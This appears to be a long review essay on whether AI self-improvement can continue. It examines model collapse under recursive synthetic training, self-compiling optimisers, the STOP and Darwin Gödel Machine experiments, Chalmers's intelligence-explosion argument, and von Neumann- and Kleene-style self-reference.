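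The second withdrawn claim, from an early version, was that a program search draws on outside information because it uses a list of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. The claim mattered because the data-processing inequality applies only when the new model depends on nothing but the old one. It was wrong because the list is the same whatever process generated the data, so it carries no information about which process that was.

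A preference for short programs can still help a learner make better use of its data. A learner with this preference, given 2, 4, 6, 8, would infer the even numbers and predict 10. But the formula 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 34. If the data came from that formula, the learner's prediction would be wrong, and only another observation could correct it. The revision accepts the inequality in full and argues only that program search can make information already in the data easier to use.

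### Copying is not improving

The revised thesis is that "closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator". Copying introduces no changes except random errors. If successors do get better, something other than copying must favour the better ones, and that mechanism should count as part of the system.

Zenil and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from isolation. A system that ran for years without human help would still have an open loop if it did experiments or submitted proofs to a checker.

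A small experiment illustrates the value of outside evidence. A computer picked 48 hidden rules from a set of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. A learner saw the first eight bits, then added one bit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the new bit came from the learner's current best guess at the rule. In the other two loops, it came from the true rule, at a random position in one and at the position where the learner was most uncertain in the other. The table gives the learner's accuracy on 64 later bits and the share of rules it identified exactly.

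| Source of new evidence | Accuracy | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True bit, random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True bit, most uncertain position | 100% | 100% |

In all three loops, the learner's guess agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted. A closed-loop learner that checked only for agreement would have detected no error, even though it did little better than chance.

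The closed loop stayed about as accurate as it was at the start, so the experiment does not show collapse. The 14 true bits unsurprisingly helped, since picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits and the learner began with eight. When the learner could choose its questions, it needed five rounds on average, about as many as the missing information would suggest.

The revision concedes that a neural network of any internal design would meet its requirement if it built testable models of the world, checked them and kept the ones that passed. The abstract adds that the developers of frontier models are already moving towards hybrids that are no longer purely statistical. The title still says the Singularity is not near without such methods, but the paper derives no date or probability, and the thesis gives no reason to expect a long delay if developers are already adding them. The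 thesis is close to a theorem for a system that only copies, so the remaining dispute is about how many real systems do only that.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Much of the work on collapse starts from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites it among several papers that found that repeated training on generated data gradually removes variety and rare cases. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), image generators trained on their predecessors' output visibly collapse, code models degrade, and in language models fluency and factual accuracy diverge.

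These results depend heavily on whether the old data is kept. *Context Collapse* (2026) studies this for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates the data for its successor. If each new data set replaces the last, the error on test data grows without limit, with probability one, but if each new data set is added to all the earlier ones, the expected error stays below a fixed bound. The paper extends 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which established convergence only on average.

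A simpler case shows why. Suppose the first generation estimates an average from 1,000 noisy measurements, then simulates 1,000 new ones around its estimate with the same amount of noise. If the next generation uses only the simulated measurements, its estimate contains the first error plus a new one. After 100 such generations, the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first estimate.

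Now suppose each generation adds its measurements to a common pool. The hundredth batch makes up only a hundredth of the pool, so its error moves the estimate a hundredth as far as it would alone. The expected squared error is the original multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds about 1.65.

By the hundredth generation, 99 per cent of the pool is simulated and no new outside data has arrived, but the estimate is still nearly as good as the first. Keeping old data prevents earlier information from being lost but adds no new information about the world, so later estimates are never better than the first on average. The hundredth model also has 100 times as much data to process as the first.

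### Errors that more data cannot fix

Zenil's copying model has only one source of error, the finite sample. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two more that build up over the generations. A model may be unable to represent the data's distribution exactly, and its training procedure may not find the best fit the model can achieve. Larger samples don't remove either error.

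This affects Zenil's correction. Suppose every generation adds one unit of the same error, such as making faces slightly too smooth. If a tenth of the training data comes from outside, each generation keeps nine tenths of the accumulated error and adds one unit, so the total levels off at ten units. If the outside share instead falls as 1/(s+2) in generation s, the total keeps growing and reaches about 500 units after 1,000 generations. So an outside share that tends to zero is safe only if the learner's own errors shrink as well.

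*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds this kind of persistent error in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It mixes a fixed share of fresh data into each generation's training data. With a share of 10 per cent, errors accumulate and the outputs become increasingly spread out, unlike in the copying model, where they become too uniform.

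*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture and identifies four sources of error. One is truncation, the error from stopping a process earlier than is ideal. The paper shows that truncation alone makes the models drift from the real data, so a constant share of fresh data can limit the damage but not remove it.

### The entropy-reservoir account

Practitioners have found several ways to prevent collapse, such as mixing in real data, learning from a teacher model, or rewarding an agent for varied behaviour. Jingwei Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, argues that they all work for the same reason. In each round of Chen's model, a system draws m examples from its current distribution, mixes them with a high-entropy "reservoir" distribution that has weight λ, and then moves as close as it can to the mixture. The reservoir could be real data,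 a teacher's output, human feedback, web search results or uniform random noise.

Jingwei Chen proves that if λ is always 0, the expected entropy ends up no higher than log m plus an allowance for fitting errors, where m is the number of examples. This bound is weak because log m is about 10 bits for 1,000 examples, while a coin flip has at most one bit of entropy to begin with, so the theorem does not imply that a model of a coin loses any entropy. Zenil's formula is more informative because it implies that diversity falls to zero when each model copies its sample exactly.

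The more useful theorem gives a lower limit. If λ never falls below some positive minimum, the entropy never falls below

λ_min × s_min

minus an allowance for fitting errors, where s_min is the lowest entropy of the reservoir. For example, a reservoir with at least 10 bits of entropy and a weight of at least 0.1 guarantees one bit. With perfect fitting, this follows from the fact that a mixture has at least the weighted average of its parts' entropies.

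The allowance for fitting errors is less secure because it relies on a limit to how sharply the slope of the entropy function can change. Shannon entropy has no such limit near a probability of zero, and the sample gives zero probability to every output missing from it.

Entropy also measures variety rather than accuracy. In Zenil's equation, the models move towards whatever distribution the outside share comes from. If that distribution is uniform noise, a constant share of it eventually makes the model's output uniform noise too, which has the highest possible entropy but contains no knowledge. Noise can help only if something else keeps the system accurate.

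Jingwei Chen's own experiments fit this reading. In one, an agent moved along a line from −10 to 10, with a modest reward peak at −2 and a higher one at 4, separated by a stretch of low reward. Without noise in its choices, the agent settled at −2. With uniform noise at a weight of 0.2, the agent crossed the low-reward stretch and settled at 4. The noise made the agent try other positions but contained no information about where the higher peak was. The reward determined which positions the agent kept.

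In another experiment, the small language model distilgpt2 trained repeatedly on its own continuations of a few fixed openings, such as "The" and "In". When it always chose the most likely next word, its text became repetitive. When it chose at random among likely words, the text stayed more varied, but the model became much worse at predicting real text. Mixing in 10 per cent real data prevented both problems.

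A third experiment ran for 60 generations on images of handwritten digits, using an image generator trained against a second network that tries to spot fakes. Without real data, the images ended as indistinguishable blurs, while a weight of 0.2 on the reservoir kept the digits recognisable. Both networks' training scores stayed low throughout, which normally suggests that training is going well. Only a classifier that took no part in the training revealed the collapse, so a self-improving system that relied on its own training scores would have missed it.

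### Which training pipelines meet the assumptions

Zenil's result about lost diversity depends on four assumptions: that new data replace the old, that nothing selects among the model's outputs, that no verifier checks them, and that the objective is always to reproduce the data. Experiments on collapse often meet all four, but most training pipelines meant to improve a model violate at least one.

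Large language models rarely train on generated text alone. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, or word fragments. They compared ordinary web pages with web pages rewritten by a model and with new textbook chapters that a model wrote on topics taken from web pages.

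When data were plentiful, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary pages needed only a fifth to a tenth of the training to match the accuracy of models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on the originals, but models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse. Models trained on a mixture with one third textbook material overtook those trained on web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained with two thirds fell behind.

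Models wrote all the text in both the rewritten pages and the textbooks. But a rewritten page keeps much of the original's content, while a textbook chapter takes little more than its topic from outside the model. The share of generated text is therefore a poor measure of how closed a training loop is. These experiments cover only one generation, so they don't show what would happen if the new models wrote the next set of pages.

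Experiments on repeated training can take in outside information even when all the training text is synthetic. In *SIGMA* (2026), each model generates continuations of real passages, so human text influences every generation. One of its set-ups also restarts training from the same base model each time, which prevents errors from building up in the weights. Another carries the weights forward, as a system that repeatedly modified itself would.

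Selection changes the outcome because the successor no longer copies the model's whole distribution of outputs. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of its attempts, a perfect copy will do the same, but a successor trained only on the correct attempts can do much better. Selection helps only if it favours the right outputs, however, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 result that biased selection can speed up collapse.

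Using a second model as the verifier may not remove the bias. Zenil and colleagues had 26 versions of language models predict sequences of digits, and compared the predictions with every possible blend of a large set of simple rules. The parts of the predictions that no blend could explain correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. They treat this finding as exploratory, but it suggests that a model checking the work of another from its family may miss some of the same errors.

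Letting a system change its own objective does not necessarily help either, because the system can raise its score by making the objective easier to satisfy. Something outside the system therefore has to test the new objective too.

Chen and colleagues' survey found that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. Almost all the new systems they reviewed for revising a model's output use an external signal, such as the results of running code or looking up sources. Methods that rely only on the model's own criticism have become rare, after earlier work found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

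The survey also describes a study of literary translation across nine language models and seven language pairs. When the models revised draft translations, the text became more fluent, but its faithfulness to the original improved less, and not consistently. The revisions mainly moved each draft towards the way the revising model would have written it.

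## The self-optimising compiler and gains that come only once

A program that works on itself can also stop improving without getting any worse. The usual example is an optimising compiler. A compiler translates the source code programmers write into machine code that a processor can run. An optimising compiler also tries to make the machine code faster, for example by doing a calculation once before a loop instead of on every pass.

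A compiler is a program, so it can compile its own source code and make itself faster. In practice, the gains stop almost at once when the faster compiler repeats the process, and some people expect self-improving AI to stall in the same way.

### Why the second round changes nothing

*Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why an optimising compiler gains speed only once from compiling itself. The compiler may change how fast a program runs, but it must not change what the program computes. The faster compiler therefore gives the same output as the slower one for every input, including the compiler's own source code.

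Let S be the source code of a new compiler, and let C₀ be an older compiler that someone else wrote. Write C(S) for the machine code that a compiler C produces from S. Then

C₁ = C₀(S), C₂ = C₁(S), C₃ = C₂(S)

C₁ and C₂ are both translations of S, so they apply the same optimisations to any program they compile. C₂ may run faster than C₁, because the new compiler produced it and the old one produced C₁. But when C₁ and C₂ each compile S, their outputs, C₂ and C₃, are identical. If C₁ takes 60 seconds to compile S and C₂ takes 40, C₃ and every later version will also take 40. This assumes that the compilers have no bugs and that their output depends only on the text they compile and not, for example, on the clock.

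The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, rely on this result to find bugs. In the three-stage build described in GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the compiler already on the machine builds the first stage from GCC's source, the first stage builds the second, and the second builds the third. The second and third stages should match exactly. If they don't, according to GCC's installation guide, the second stage has normally compiled GCC incorrectly, and the user should report a potentially serious bug. A third stage that ran faster than the second would therefore normally indicate a fault.

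Further gains come when people change the source. Suppose a programmer adds a new optimisation to S. The first new build contains the optimisation but doesn't benefit from it, because the old version of the compiler compiled that build. The second build does benefit, and the third is identical to the second.

A compiler can also use data about its own runs. GCC can build a version of itself that counts how often each branch runs, run it on typical work, and use the counts to build a faster version. In tests with GCC 3.3, this made compiling C programs about 7 per cent faster. Repeating this with the same work would gain little or nothing, because the faster version takes each branch of the source code just as often.

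### Gains of 20 per cent, 3 per cent and nothing

Yampolskiy gives an example he credits to the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen. An optimiser makes itself perhaps 20 per cent faster on the first application and 3 per cent faster on the second, and after a few more rounds it stops improving. Together, the first two gains make it 23.6 per cent faster (1.20 × 1.03 = 1.236). The figures are illustrative.

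The third stage in the GCC example gains nothing because GCC compiles the same source code every time. An optimiser could achieve the second gain by rewriting its own source code and then rewriting the result. The first pass might replace a function call with the function's body, which shows that a test inside it always has the same outcome. The second pass can then delete the test. This process must stop too, because the time a program takes on a given input is a whole number of steps and can't fall forever. In practice it stops much sooner, when the optimiser's rules no longer change anything.

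Yampolskiy concludes more broadly that systems with positive feedback always end up in an attractor, a region they can't leave. This is too general, because savings at a fixed interest rate also have positive feedback, and in the mathematical model the balance grows without limit.

He also cites Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimization", for cases where one component of a system optimises another. A compiler that compiles itself fits the term even though it is both the optimiser and the thing optimised, because its rules for choosing optimisations stay as the programmers wrote them and only the speed at which the machine carries them out changes.

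Yudkowsky used the compiler example in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He did not intend it as an argument against self-improvement in general. Hanson had brought up Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools to help them build better tools. He asked why, if such loops lead to runaway progress, Engelbart's team had not pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that a compiler might make itself 50 per cent faster, "but only once", and that Engelbart's tools had a similar weakness. They helped people type and edit, but did little for the thinking that goes into an invention. Someone who expects an editor to save 20 per cent of the work of writing will save only 2 per cent if they have overestimated the share spent struggling with the typewriter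 by a factor of ten.

Hanson's explanation was instead that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so no small team gets far ahead. He also questioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that computers had made people only about 10 per cent more productive. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only the gains that help people make still better tools.

### No perfect compiler

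A compiler that has stopped improving has usually not found the best possible code, and no compiler can always find it. A Harvey Mudd College lecture proves this for program size. Suppose a compiler always produced the smallest program that behaves like the original. It would turn any program that runs forever without printing anything into a single instruction that jumps to itself. To find out whether a program halts, one could remove its print instructions, compile it and check whether the result is that single instruction. This would solve the halting problem, so such a compiler can't exist.

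The same idea gives a way to improve any correct compiler C. Let P be a program that runs C on P's own text. If the result is the one-instruction loop, P halts. Otherwise P runs forever and prints nothing. C cannot turn P into the loop, because P would then halt and C would have changed its behaviour. So P runs forever, and C does not reduce P to its shortest version. Adding a line to C that recognises P and outputs the loop gives a new compiler that is better on one program and just as good on all others. One could repeat this endlessly, but the gains would be useless in practice, like those of the predictor that learns one extra sequence at a time.

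A program called a superoptimiser can find the best version of a short piece of code without loops. It tries every sequence of instructions, shortest first, until it finds one with the same effect as the original. The search soon becomes impractical. With 100 possible instructions, there are 10 billion sequences of five instructions and 10^20 sequences of ten.

Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any chosen speed-up, such as reducing a running time t to its logarithm, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. With the logarithmic speed-up, if the first program takes 2^1000 steps on an input where the speed-up holds, the second takes at most 1,000. The second program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and this process never ends.

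A self-improving program couldn't simply work its way along this series, because no general method finds the faster program from the slower one. The finitely many exceptions may also include every input that anyone would ever use. Blum's functions are artificial, whereas many ordinary tasks have a known minimum. For example, sorting a million names by comparing pairs of them takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and standard methods already need only about 20 million.

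### Specialising the specialiser

Program specialisation, or partial evaluation, gives another way to apply an optimiser to itself. A specialiser takes a program and part of its input, and produces a version of the program that needs only the rest of the input. For example, given a program that computes x to the power n and the value n = 5, it might produce a program that multiplies five x's together without a loop or counter. If p is a program with inputs a and b, then spec(p, a) is a program that takes b and returns what p would return given a and b.

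In the 1970s Yoshihiko Futamura worked out what happens when p is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs by executing their source code step by step. The results are known as the Futamura projections.

| Specialisation | Result |
|---|---|
| spec(interpreter, program) | A compiled version of the program |
| spec(spec, interpreter) | A compiler |
| spec(spec, spec) | A program that turns interpreters into compilers |

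An interpreter takes two inputs, a program and that program's data. If the program is known in advance, the specialiser can read it once, leaving a program that takes only the data. Anyone who does this for many programs gives the specialiser the same interpreter each time, so it makes sense to specialise the specialiser to that interpreter, which produces a compiler. The third line applies the same reasoning to the case where compilers are needed for many languages.

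Let G be the program in the third line. By definition, G(p) = spec(spec, p) for any program p. If p is the specialiser itself, then

G(spec) = spec(spec, spec) = G

The next application therefore returns the program it started with. Getting a compiler out of an interpreter is a large gain that needs no new ideas beyond the specialiser, but further applications add nothing. Even that gain depends on how good the specialiser is. A specialised version always exists, but the simplest one stores the known input and runs the original program, which saves no time.

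The optimiser in Yampolskiy's example uses a related method, supercompilation, which Valentin Turchin developed. A supercompiler traces the ways a program could run when some of its data is unknown, and writes a new program from the trace. It can make bigger changes than most compilers, such as merging two passes through a list into one. But it too must preserve what the program computes, so its rules stay the same when it optimises itself.

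### How much compiler research has gained

Compilers have also improved slowly with people working on them. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting made a rough estimate of the rate. He assumed that a compiler's optimisations make typical programs run about four times as fast, and that researchers had been working on optimisation for about 36 years. On those assumptions, compiler research had doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, or increased it by about 4 per cent a year. Hardware was then getting about 60 per cent faster each year.

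The programmer Arseny Kapoulkine later compared two versions of the LLVM compiler released about ten years apart. In his tests, code compiled by the newer version ran 10 to 20 per cent faster, or 1 to 2 per cent a year. The newer version also took about twice as long to compile a program, so any speed the compiler gained from its own faster code did not make up for the extra work it did.

These figures exclude the benefit of letting people write in more convenient languages, which may matter more. They are also little evidence of what a program could achieve by redesigning its algorithms. A compiler won't normally replace a slow sorting method with a fast one, for example.

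### When the optimiser runs out of time

The argument that the second round changes nothing fails if the compiler has a deadline. Suppose it works through a very long list of possible optimisations and after ten minutes outputs the best code it has found. A faster version gets further down the list in ten minutes, so it can produce better code from the same source, and the result may be faster still.

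Yudkowsky noticed this exception but didn't expect much from it. In his example, the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, so in the second round it does 20 per cent more optimising in the same time. If the benefit is proportional to the work done, the speed s after each round is

new s = 1 + 0.2 × old s

Starting from 1, this gives speeds of 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and so on, approaching the solution of s = 1 + 0.2s, which is 1.25. The compiler therefore never becomes more than 25 per cent faster than at the start. Yudkowsky calls the assumption of proportional benefits unrealistic, and the real limit would probably be lower because the easiest optimisations usually come first.

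But the ceiling depends entirely on the 0.2. At 0.5 the compiler would end up twice as fast, at 0.9 ten times as fast, and at 1 or more the model would have no ceiling. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky attributes the failure of self-optimising compilers to output that is "flat or bounded". An ordinary compiler's output is flat in this sense because the compiler applies all its rules and stops, so extra time makes no difference.

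Even a program that rewrites its own rules may run out of improvements. Yudkowsky's example is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It used rules of thumb to design things such as electronic circuits and fleets for the war game Traveller, and it had other rules for revising these rules and themselves. For example, it started with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". EURISKO became Traveller champion without having played a human before. But its revisions led to too few further revisions, even though Lenat helped by removing bad rules, and eventually he could get no further improvements from it.

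Yudkowsky thinks EURISKO failed because it changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, and lacked the abstract knowledge that lets people guess which changes are worth trying. Lenat's own theory led him to spend decades on Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. Hanson found that theory quite plausible.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models have much of the programming knowledge that EURISKO lacked. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used one in a program that improves itself. They wrote a short "improver" that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself:

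Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by the quality of the code it produces for some test task. The improver may call the model only a limited number of times, so it is like the compiler with a deadline. An improver that uses its calls more effectively can find different and better code.

The main test task was a harder version of Lu's example, in which an agent learns which positions in a string of bits determine the string's label. The strings had ten bits instead of three, and some of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new instances rose over the first three rounds, although individual runs sometimes got worse between rounds.

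Weaker models made the improver worse on average. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 per cent or more. GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its strategies was to replace random bits of text in the code, which did little damage to a short solution but ruined the longer improver. Some runs got stuck with an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Such an improver can never change again, so it is a fixed point like GCC's third stage, except that it is useless. Scores fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open-weight model, partly because many of its changes were harmless edits to things like documentation.

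Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers from four rounds with GPT-4 on five new tasks, without changing it further. The table gives the scores of the solutions it produced.

| Task | Original improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying logical conditions (3SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network to cut the most links | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Hidden positions, with all labels correct | 59.3% | 81.7% |
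| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The prompts used during self-improvement never mentioned the first task, so the improver had not simply memorised a trick for it. GPT-4 had changed the improver's search method, whereas an optimising compiler never changes itself in this way. GPT-4 proposed, for example, keeping several of the best attempts and developing each one further, and accepting worse versions early on to avoid getting stuck.

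This is not full RSI, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, because the language model stayed the same throughout. The scores also measure how well an improver does on other tasks, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that is better at those may not be better at improving itself. Three rounds of rising scores therefore don't show that each improvement made the next one easier to find. The scoring also needed checking, because in an early version some programs returned their answers in an unexpected format and got an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent.

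Later systems have run for longer and on more realistic tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite its own code over 80 rounds, again without changing the language model. The system kept an archive of earlier versions, so it could return to one that had looked less promising at first. Its success rate on a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20 to 50 per cent. When the researchers instead left all the rewriting to the original agent, scores rose at first, but the gains tapered off quickly.

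## The case that self-improvement can continue

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress lasted longer when improved agents did the rewriting than when the original agent did all of it. I. J. Good's argument would explain this, because a better designer should be able to design an even better one. Chalmers turned that argument into a proof by induction, which makes its assumptions easier to find.

The claim that self-improvement can continue is weaker than the singularity hypothesis. As *Against the singularity hypothesis* formulates it, that hypothesis also requires accelerating growth in some quantity, such as the general intelligence of artificial agents, and a discontinuity in human history.

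### Chalmers's induction

Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI₀ its designer, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Let AIₙ₊₁ be a machine designed by AIₙ and at least δ more intelligent than it. Chalmers argues that if AIₙ exists, it will create AIₙ₊₁ unless something stops it from using its abilities. Enough of these increases add up to superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

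The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) be x's level of some ability, and let G′(x) be the highest level that x can give to a system it designs. The thesis is that whenever G(a) > G(b),

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers. By the thesis, the best machine AI₁ can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designers could design. Since they designed AI₁, this new machine is also at least 10 per cent more intelligent than AI₁. The same reasoning applies to every later machine, and 49 such steps give a hundredfold increase.

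For a hundredfold increase, the thesis only has to hold for those 49 generations of one kind of machine. The ability G could also be something narrower than intelligence, such as programming, as long as other abilities rise with it.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. If a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers replied that δ is a fixed minimum by definition, so the gains in his series can't shrink like this. He is right, but this doesn't establish whether AIₙ can always design a machine that meets the definition. Chalmers accepts that this is the main question, and says he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis.

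His own evidence for the thesis is informal. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. This second point is a reason to expect that better minds are possible, but not that each one could find the next.

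Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles include a ceiling on intelligence, an inability to build the first machine, and diminishing returns. Correlation obstacles arise if improving one ability doesn't improve others, for example if programs get better at programming but not at science. Manifestation obstacles, such as disasters, shortages or a decision not to build the next machine, prevent a system from using its abilities. He considers a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention the most likely reason for the process to stop.

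A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher, and argued that because a superteacher could teach even better teachers, there should be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and suspects that the capacity of the brain would limit the gains. Designing machines may be different from teaching, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument isn't enough to establish that an intelligence explosion would occur.

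### Von Neumann's threshold

Machines usually make things simpler than themselves. A car factory, for example, contains the plans for the car as well as all the tools to build it. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether this must be true of every machine. His answer, quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), was that machines above a critical size can produce machines as complex as themselves or more so, while those below it produce only simpler ones.

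Von Neumann used "complexity" to mean "the potentiality to do things", not the length of a description. The bound on Kolmogorov complexity therefore doesn't contradict him, since a program can become far more capable while its Kolmogorov complexity barely rises.

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of parts. It consists of a constructor A, which can build any machine from a coded description, a copier B, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller C. The machine also carries a description of A, B and C together. C first has B copy this description, then has A build a new machine from it. C then attaches the copy to the new machine and releases them, and the new machine can reproduce in the same way.

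If the description also covers an extra device D, which the parent lacks, the offspring will have D and pass it on to its own offspring. A machine can therefore produce something more complex than itself. A random error in the description of A, B or C will often leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but an error in the description of D can create a variation that later generations inherit and natural selection can act on.

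The construction shows that offspring need not be simpler than their parents, but it doesn't ensure that D is useful. Someone must design a useful D, or random errors must produce one and the environment must select for it. In the second case, the information about what works comes from outside the machine.

*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made the threshold exact. It defines a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases this rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring. An entity can avoid the decline if and only if its rank reaches a certain level. The paper also derives the minimum information needed to specify such an entity. These theorems concern the ability to reproduce, so they don't imply that offspring improve at anything else.

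### Programs that use their own code

A machine that contains a complete description of itself sounds impossible, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using one description in two ways. A follows it as a set of instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. The same trick works in English:

Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

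Following this instruction produces a copy of the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. A program that prints its own source code is called a quine.

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem is more general. Let f be any procedure that always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another. Kleene proved that there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). For example, if f turns a program p into a program that prints the length of p, then e prints its own length.

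The proof starts with a definition. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, then runs the result as a program on whatever input d(u) receives. Let v be a program that computes f(d(u)) when given u, and let e be d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v's own text, which gives f(d(v)), or f(e). It then runs f(e) on its input, so e behaves exactly like f(e).

A program can therefore obtain its own text without being given it, and then inspect, simulate or edit it. In practice, self-improving software rarely needs this construction because it can read its source code from a file.

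Less encouragingly, the theorem also implies that no automatic method of rewriting programs can improve the behaviour of every program it rewrites. For any such method, some program behaves exactly the same after it is rewritten, although it could run faster.

### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improvement has a threshold similar to von Neumann's. By "introspection" they mean a program's ability to simulate its own operation, and they make no claim about consciousness. Their self-improving program produces each new version by the rule

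next version = M(V(f_T(current version)))

Here f_T simulates the current version for at most T steps, V evaluates the simulation, and M modifies the code. By Kleene's recursion theorem, such a program exists for any V and M that always finish. The Introspection Threshold Conjecture is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of architecture.

The paper proves several theorems about such programs, but not the conjecture itself. According to one theorem, such a program can reach every possible source code in a finite number of steps. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in order, so the program would reach terrible code as readily as good code. The theorem is also too strong as stated, because under the paper's definitions each program's own evaluator and modifier determine its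 next version. A program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged will therefore never reach any other code. The proof shows only that for each target, some modifiers lead to it.

By another theorem, a program that can make any chosen change to any part of itself and leave the rest intact must be able to write out its whole text. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, so the program must store a description and reconstruct the rest, as von Neumann's machine does. This assumes that the program computes its own changes and that nothing outside supplies its code. A program that reads its code from a file doesn't meet the second condition. A program can also improve without being able to change every part of itself. In STOP, for example, the improver found better search methods while the language model stayed the same.

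The third result is that if V checks proofs and M searches for them, the program makes the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine. It also has the same guarantee that, if its axioms are consistent, each rewrite it makes is better by the program's own measure than waiting for another. But it may never find a rewrite it can prove beneficial.

Zhang and colleagues then apply the idea to language models, which they describe as having only "quasi-introspection". They cite one experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. Another study, of 21 models, attributed apparent self-knowledge about language to similarities between models instead of privileged access to their own internal states. A language model also has no established way to read and change its own weights, which are far too large to fit in the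 text it can process at once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show that current models have crossed the threshold.

Whether such a threshold exists is a separate question. Igor Aleksander made a similar claim in his commentary on Chalmers, that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning could reach greater intelligence by a different route. People have also improved their scientific methods for centuries without a complete description of their own brains.

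### The bootstrap fallacy and universality

Critics found a different reason for doubt in the history of AI before language models. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes their view that the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine is a "bootstrap fallacy". The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found AI as a field, listed self-improvement among its seven topics. Half a century later, every system built to improve itself had "run out of steam" at a disappointingly low level.

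Hall observed that systems that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, while more general systems "learned" only when people programmed them. Lenat's AM and its successor EURISKO were the best-known failures, though they came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Automatic programming was a strong field for about 25 years and then largely disappeared. Genetic programming survived but reached a similar limit on the complexity of what it could find. This part of the record is now out of date because language models can write useful code and revise the programs that direct them.

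Hall accepted that the experimental evidence then supported the critics, but questioned whether it applied to all possible machines. He suggested that the systems that failed might have been below some level of generality at which a program could improve itself without limit. He called this level "universality", by analogy with Turing's universal machine, which can imitate every other machine. Reaching human level might not be enough, because a machine that could build its equal would not necessarily be able to build its superior, and running it a thousand times faster wouldn't by itself change that.

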